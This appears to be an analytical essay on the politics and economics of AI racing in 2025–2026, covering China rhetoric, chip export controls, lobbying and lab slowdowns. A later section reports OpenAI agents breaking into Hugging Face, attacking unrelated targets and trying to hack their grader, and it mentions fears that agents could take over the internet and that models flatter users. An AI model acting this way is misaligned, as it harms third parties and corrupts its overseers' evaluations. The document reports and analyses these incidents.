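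| American Edge Project, which Meta funds, 2025 | No separate AI laws in each state | State laws would help China to "surge ahead" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Looser copyright rules on training data | American AI had to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

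Anthropic and Nvidia draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry between nations, and each company's conclusion suits its business. This is the best evidence that companies use the race to serve their business interests, but it doesn't show that any of them is insincere.

OpenAI made its copyright request in comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy, where it mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to the country in every proposal. It also asked for faster data centre construction and more government use of AI. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on the cover, and promised both, along with efforts to discourage state AI laws. But President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, so the administration may have needed little persuading.

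Politicians of both parties had already accepted that the United States was racing China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race led American lawmakers to sacrifice regulation at home. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In August 2025, his colleague Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China.

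### Land, power and contracts

Data centres need land, water, minerals and large amounts of electricity. Srnicek argues, according to Public Seminar, that companies can get these only with help from a state willing to secure supply chains, grant tax breaks and override local opposition. *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, by Hart-Landsberg (2026), adds that the industry has also obtained subsidies for chipmakers and data centres and an expansion of fossil fuel production.

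National rivalry gives firms a convenient argument for overruling neighbours who object to data centres, and faster approval can be worth a lot to them. If a company has bought $10 billion of chips that will be useful for five years, each year that a late permit leaves them without a building costs it about $2 billion. In 2026 the head of the American Edge Project claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed and whose backers justified it by the need to stay competitive.

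Military contracts matter most to a different group of companies. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI to armies, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Jacobin suggests that Pentagon money also tempted the big AI companies to drop their opposition to military work. But the Defense Department's entire budget request for AI in 2024 was about $1.8 billion, and OpenAI now takes in more than five times that in a quarter. Even if military budgets for AI have grown a lot since, the labs may value the government's goodwill more than its contracts.

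### How real is the race with China?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued against the race story in *US-China AI Race* (2023). It found companies and defence officials citing competition with China to argue against antitrust enforcement and privacy law, and for more public money for AI development, which it expected to strengthen the biggest firms. In 2018 a photographer caught Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former defence officials wrote to oppose new competition bills, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to Big Tech.

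Meanwhile, China was doing the opposite of what this argument assumed. From late 2020 its government fined its own technology companies, blocked mergers, passed data-protection laws and stopped the $34 billion stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a 2025 paper on the rhetoric of the race. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, the paper calls the contest for global dominance a fiction in important respects, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. The people promoting the idea of this contest are nearly all Western, and many of them stand to gain from investment or looser rules. On this view, the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

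Evidence from Chinese policy supports much of this. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and never mentions AGI, and that the government has not pooled the country's compute for one large effort. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), still said in October that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

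"Fiction" may be too strong a word. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in December the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best American models on sale. Srnicek thinks China concentrates on using AI widely because it is short of advanced chips. If so, China's restraint could end once it has enough chips.

### Warnings of catastrophe

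The AI Now Institute complains that companies use China to escape safety rules. Andre Damon's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) makes almost the reverse claim, that alarm about safety itself serves American power. It appeared on 15 September, a week after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Dario Amodei then called for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly endorsed the call.

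Damon accepts that the dangers are real. He argues that politicians and the press turned a genuine warning into an emergency, much as the Bush administration did with Iraqi weapons in 2002, to tie AI more closely to the state. The labs would choose their own evaluators instead of facing binding regulation, and government secrecy and legal immunity would shield them from the public.

The White House Accord of the same month was voluntary, which fits the part of the argument about binding rules. Anthropic's position also fits, since it combines warnings about safety with calls to deny China chips. But Damon also counts Bernie Sanders among those who contributed to the alarm, and Sanders had joined two Chinese scientists on a panel that year to call for international cooperation on regulation, for which conservatives attacked him. The same warning can serve opposite policies, so its usefulness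 to Washington is weak evidence about why people gave it. Coxon gave up unvested shares to leave the industry.

### Two factions and one chip policy

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed direction several times, which is hard to explain if a single national interest drives it.

| Date | Decision | Access for Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips | Harder |
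| May 2025 | Trump administration says it will not enforce a Biden rule on licences for chip exports worldwide | Easier |
| 2025 | It blocks Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, then allows it | Harder, then easier |
| January 2026 | It agrees to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Easier |
| May 2026 | It reminds exporters that Chinese-owned firms need licences wherever they are | Harder |
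| November 2026 | It requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Harder |

Srnicek attributes the reversals to a split among American technology companies, caused by their different ways of making money. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computing, so both gain from open markets. A lab such as OpenAI sells access to a model, and a Chinese lab with good enough chips could offer a similar model for less. Policy changes as one side or the other wins over the administration. Cerkez, reviewing the same book, instead sees a split between the established giants and a "new tech right" of smaller companies such as Palantir and Anduril, which depend more on state contracts and so care less about free trade. Anduril took over a $22 billion military headset programme from Microsoft.

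Some firms' stated positions fit the capital accumulation explanation. Nvidia called export controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted stronger ones. Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, has the clearest public record of supporting stronger controls. The H20 decision fits the explanation best. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that it took personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to change Trump's mind.

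Companies' statements are an imperfect guide to their interests, because companies may adjust what they say to what the administration will accept. In March 2025, according to Phenomenal World, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should get leading American hardware. By September, after the H20 decision, AMD's chief executive was praising the spread of American technology abroad.

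The factions also own parts of each other, since Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic. Transformer lists David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, as an investor in both Palantir and Amazon, two companies that Cerkez's version places on opposite sides. When chips are scarce, Amazon and Microsoft also have some reason to want fewer sent to China.

With the H200 rule, officials tried to satisfy several groups at once, including Nvidia, which gains a market in China, and American chip buyers, who get priority. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order. China can receive at most half as many units as American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

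The tightening of export controls since then is a harder test. The export bureau presented its May guidance as a clarification of a 2023 requirement. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz traces this gap to the administration's decision to drop the Biden rule. ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an attempt to stop Chinese developers from using data centres in third countries over the internet.

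Srnicek's theory could attribute both steps to the labs, but there is no public evidence that the labs secured them. The theory explains Nvidia's side better. Huang had resigned the week before the November rule, during a company investigation into an alleged link to Chinese intelligence, which he disputes. He has since returned, but Nvidia was badly placed to lobby at the time. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) also reports divisions within the administration.

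Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China, even those it had permission to sell there (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Sales of these chips had reached $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

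The Chinese government also affected chip sales. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim of selling chips to China was to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

### A state as one player

Many models of an international AI race, including Tan's, treat each state as one player with one interest. Rendall and colleagues mostly reason about America and China this way, and describe a security dilemma in which each side's attempt to make itself safer frightens the other into doing the same. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) reports a similar claim by the historian Niall Ferguson, that the race between the superpowers largely explains the race between American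 companies.

Suppose selling a batch of chips to China would earn Nvidia $20 billion, cost American labs $5 billion in business lost to Chinese rivals, and damage national security by an amount officials value at $10 billion. A government that weighed all three would allow the sale, since the country would gain $5 billion overall. It would change its decision only if a figure changed, for example if officials came to value the damage at more than $15 billion. If policy depends instead on who last persuaded the president, it can change while all three figures stay the same. Models with one player per country leave out this possibility, and the possibility that a company exaggerates the damage.

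A single player could still reverse course if it changed its idea of winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory, which calls for strict controls on chips, from economic victory, which is more like a race to secure oil. Trump's advisers leaned towards economic victory. Several of them doubted that AGI was close, and Sacks said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Because that belief suits Nvidia so well, we cannot tell from the H20 decision whether the lobbying or the belief came first.

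Phenomenal World offers a third explanation, a split between security officials, who sincerely believe in a struggle with China, and business leaders, who see export controls as lost sales. This explains why export controls were tightened twice in 2026 more easily than Srnicek's theory does, because it allows officials to act without any company's support.

### Governments with aims of their own

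Security specialists would say that this account overstates the influence of companies. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, by Dodge and Hochberg (2026), argues that America and China are investing heavily because AI can greatly increase a state's power. On that view, a government would want to lead in AI even if no company had lobbied it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the cold-war language largely to officials and policy commentators who regard AI as a security matter.

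The October 2022 controls are good evidence for this. They came a month before ChatGPT, when the labs were small, and they cost Nvidia sales. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that officials first worried about misuse of advanced AI in general, and then increasingly about China reaching AGI first. Industry had some involvement, since Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the commission that called for tighter controls. Transformer also points to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has close links to Anthropic and is Transformer's main funder. But Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophe, so it is a poor example of capital seeking profit.

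The two explanations also depend on each other to some extent. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* observes that companies make most of the breakthroughs in AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. A state that wants powerful AI therefore has to get it from companies, which can ask for something in return. The companies would gain nothing by mentioning China if officials did not already fear it.

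Security aims explain chip controls and military spending much better than they explain looser copyright rules or the campaigns against state safety laws. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would have good reason to want more thorough testing of the models its army uses. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in *The A.I. Cold War* that companies are using the arms race to avoid that scrutiny.

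## Slowdowns and differences between firms

Slowdowns are the hardest race behaviour to explain by profit. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took some steps to invite inspectors in and to slow down. If labs talked about China only to escape scrutiny, as Khlaaf suggests, they would have had no reason to do either.

### From July to November 2026

In July, before their companies spoke up, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

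Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small.

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every human working day (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases Pachocki as promising that OpenAI would hold back further scaling alone if necessary, but saying that one company could not do enough.

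On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, writing that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. In an interview the next day with Mills (2026), *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead people to cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

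Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. His reasons for pacing were that AI was starting to speed up the building of better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these proposals.

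Competition continued in the meantime. On 23 September OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models and cut prices by up to half, according to headlines listed beside Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. According to the same list, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced model by 27 September, and it postponed a release two days later.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it has four layers of safety controls and audits, but no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits might still lead labs to spend more on safety. But in Gan's model, racing carries a 53.6 per cent risk of catastrophe even if every lab puts a quarter of its compute into safety research, compared with 4.1 per cent under a common rule on speed.

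David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in late September and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's practice of launching products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

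On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to safety-related work.

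### What six weeks buys

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effect of these measures with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Measure | Status | Modelled delay |
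|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Anthropic has adopted it | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model to improve later ones | Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 37 days for superintelligence |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | Amodei proposes it as law | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 126 days for superintelligence if the wait is 60 days |

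Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The delay is short because the rest of a lab's research continues while it waits. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, but the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). After Amodei's first essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a precipice, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Both judgements could be right. A lab with a three-month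 lead would lose half of it on its next product, while later models would arrive almost on schedule. The delay may therefore matter more for Anthropic's sales than for how much time the public gains.

### Protecting the leaders

Fudenberg and Koh cite two critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their rents. The critics are Cory Doctorow, a writer known for attacking big technology companies, and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm lobbies against AI regulation. If compulsory testing cost $100 million a model, for instance, it would take 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but more than the whole revenue of many start-ups.

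Leading labs could also gain from slowing down together. Suppose again that the lab with the best model collects $40 of rent a year, and that staying ahead takes four new models a year at $8 each, which leaves a profit of $8. If a rule limited labs to two new models a year, the same lab would make $24. Amodei argues that labs would not lose their commercial advantage by coordinating their pace, but that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

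His proposals fit this reading only in part. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, which would hold back the Chinese labs that sell the cheapest rival models. But he also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress and companies to remain liable for harm, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company looking for protection would more naturally ask for one weak federal law and relief from lawsuits. The 60-day wait would burden the leaders most, because it would apply to models much more capable than existing ones. A lab also gains no rent by slowing down alone.

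### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and their closing price that day valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic announced the delay.

The order of events gives reason for suspicion, because the September commitment to evaluators did not reduce sales and the expensive step came after investors had paid. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while winning the race and preparing a stock market listing, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects to letting him decide how the industry should act on it.

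However, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on news of the delay, having fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders were demanding speed. If Anthropic had expected this reaction, it would have gained by announcing the delay before it sold the shares.

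OpenAI's pause is harder to explain by the need for funding. The company stopped training and postponed a release in late September while it was trying to raise money from private investors, when that need should have made it hurry.

### Is the danger real?

Marxists disagree about how dangerous AI could become. Wittekindt (2026), in *Is AI going to kill us all?*, argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible with today's technology because bottlenecks limit progress and models get their abilities from knowledge people have already produced. Akrawi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes Coxon's warning seriously, noting that tens of thousands of people have signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

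Recent evidence counts against part of Wittekindt's case. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times the old rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Bottlenecks may still stop this acceleration later, but they have not prevented it from starting.

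The media scholar Nick Couldry, writing in Jacobin in November, traces misalignment to the pursuit of profit. Robinson's criticism supports a narrower claim, that rushed launches leave too little time to find faults. It does not explain why OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grader, which might also happen at a university that rewarded its agents for high scores.

### Fear of a shared disaster

In strategic models, firms hold back when they fear a disaster that would hit them all, and this fits the timing well. The Hugging Face attack and the acceleration in research both raised the apparent hazard before the calls for pacing began. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, they could have moved the labs from the range where racing is the only equilibrium into the range where either racing or pacing can last. Each lab's choice would then depend heavily on what it expects its rivals to do, which would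 explain why executives published essays addressed to the whole industry.

The model also explains Anthropic's first step, because evaluators inside a lab could tell its rivals whether the lab had kept its word. But they would do little to reassure OpenAI unless Anthropic let them report their findings.

A company that cared only about its own profits might also slow down a little without expecting anything in return. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion and a serious accident would destroy half of that. If waiting six weeks cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, it saves the owners $7.5 billion on average, so they would wait if the delay cost $5 billion in lost sales. If another six weeks cost the same but cut the chance by only half a point, worth $3.75 billion, they would go ahead. The public would bear other losses and might want them to wait much longer. The short delays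 of 2026 are therefore consistent with both profit-seeking and strategic restraint.

### The people who build the models

Both explanations treat a lab as a single decision-maker, although many of the warnings came from employees. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

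Labour-process theory can explain why that works, since labs still depend on a small number of top researchers. Automating research would weaken this restraint.

But the timing gives limited support to the idea that employees forced the slowdown. Pachocki's call came before Coxon resigned. The July statement came before both, but its signatories asked for government action rather than for their own employers to slow down. Robinson left after OpenAI paused its training, or at about the same time.

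### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The two labs compete for the same customers and researchers, are both public benefit corporations, and owe enormous sums for compute. If commercial pressure determined how careful a lab was, they should be similarly careful.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Accord and kept launching products in September, and each then delayed a larger model. But OpenAI slowed down after accidents of its own, while Anthropic says it did so without having had one, though it had reported similar but less severe incidents.

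The differences over regulation are greater. Pachocki wants international coordination to enforce formal safety standards, while his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund that opposes some AI rules. Anthropic's chief executive wants binding federal law, with states free to go further. Meta, which needs outside money less than either lab, funds a group that campaigned against separate state laws.

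Spending on safety is hardest to compare. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, reducing and explaining risks, but he gives no figure. Outsiders can count a move of 100 people, though they would also need to know how many stayed on capability work.

### Does safety sell?

A defender of the capital account could reply that Anthropic is more careful because it sells mainly to businesses, which pay for reliable products. If this is right, Amazon and Google should be equally careful, since they sell AI to many of the same businesses. It would also mean that labs spend mostly on the kinds of safety that customers notice.

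Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, offer some support for the second prediction. They observe that developers have made models better at staying within their guardrails and using email and the web, improvements a business would notice quickly. But the models still flatter people and sound confident when they lack the answer, which they attribute to developers' choice to please users.

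The November delay fits the prediction less well. Customers gain little when a company makes them wait six more weeks for a better model so that its weights are harder to steal. Amodei says the effect he describes among recruits occurs only sometimes among customers, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. But Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice.

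### Technology's problems and capitalism's

Sanders and Schneier separate the failings of AI from the failings of the system that deploys it. They give the example of an AI assistant for doctors, which could give each doctor more time with patients or let managers assign one doctor five times the patients and dismiss the other four. They argue that market incentives, not the technology, will decide which happens. For the same reason, they say that nothing in the technology requires companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale. Their main counterexample is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data using existing public computers.

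In 2026, the agents' attacks on the wrong targets were a technological problem, but OpenAI's decision about how soon to give them enough freedom to carry them out was partly commercial. A pause gives researchers time to work on the technological problem, but the commercial incentive to hurry will still be there when it ends.

The claim about scale is weaker, because larger training runs make models more capable, and a public body that wanted the best model would also have reason to build large ones. The Swiss developers were not trying to win the race, so Apertus cannot show whether public ownership would slow the race.

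### Can the capital accounts explain anything?

The events of the autumn make it easy to accuse critics of capitalism of having an answer for everything. When a lab warns of catastrophe, they can say it is advertising how powerful its product is. The date of Anthropic's announcement also fits two opposite explanations. One is that the company held back the costly news until it had sold its shares. The other is that the essays were publicity for the listing. If so, the talk of pacing should have faded after the listing, but Anthropic took its most expensive step 11 days later.

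A similar objection applies to game theory, since Fudenberg and Koh's middle range fits both racing and pacing. But their model predicts which changes favour pacing, so a researcher could check whether labs slow down after such changes.

Critics could make their claims equally testable by stating in advance how much a lab would sacrifice. If owners tolerate only delays that pay for themselves, Anthropic should start its next training run as soon as a rival threatens its lead, even if its security has not improved enough. If it waited past January while OpenAI took its customers, and no law required the wait, profit would be a poor explanation for the delay.
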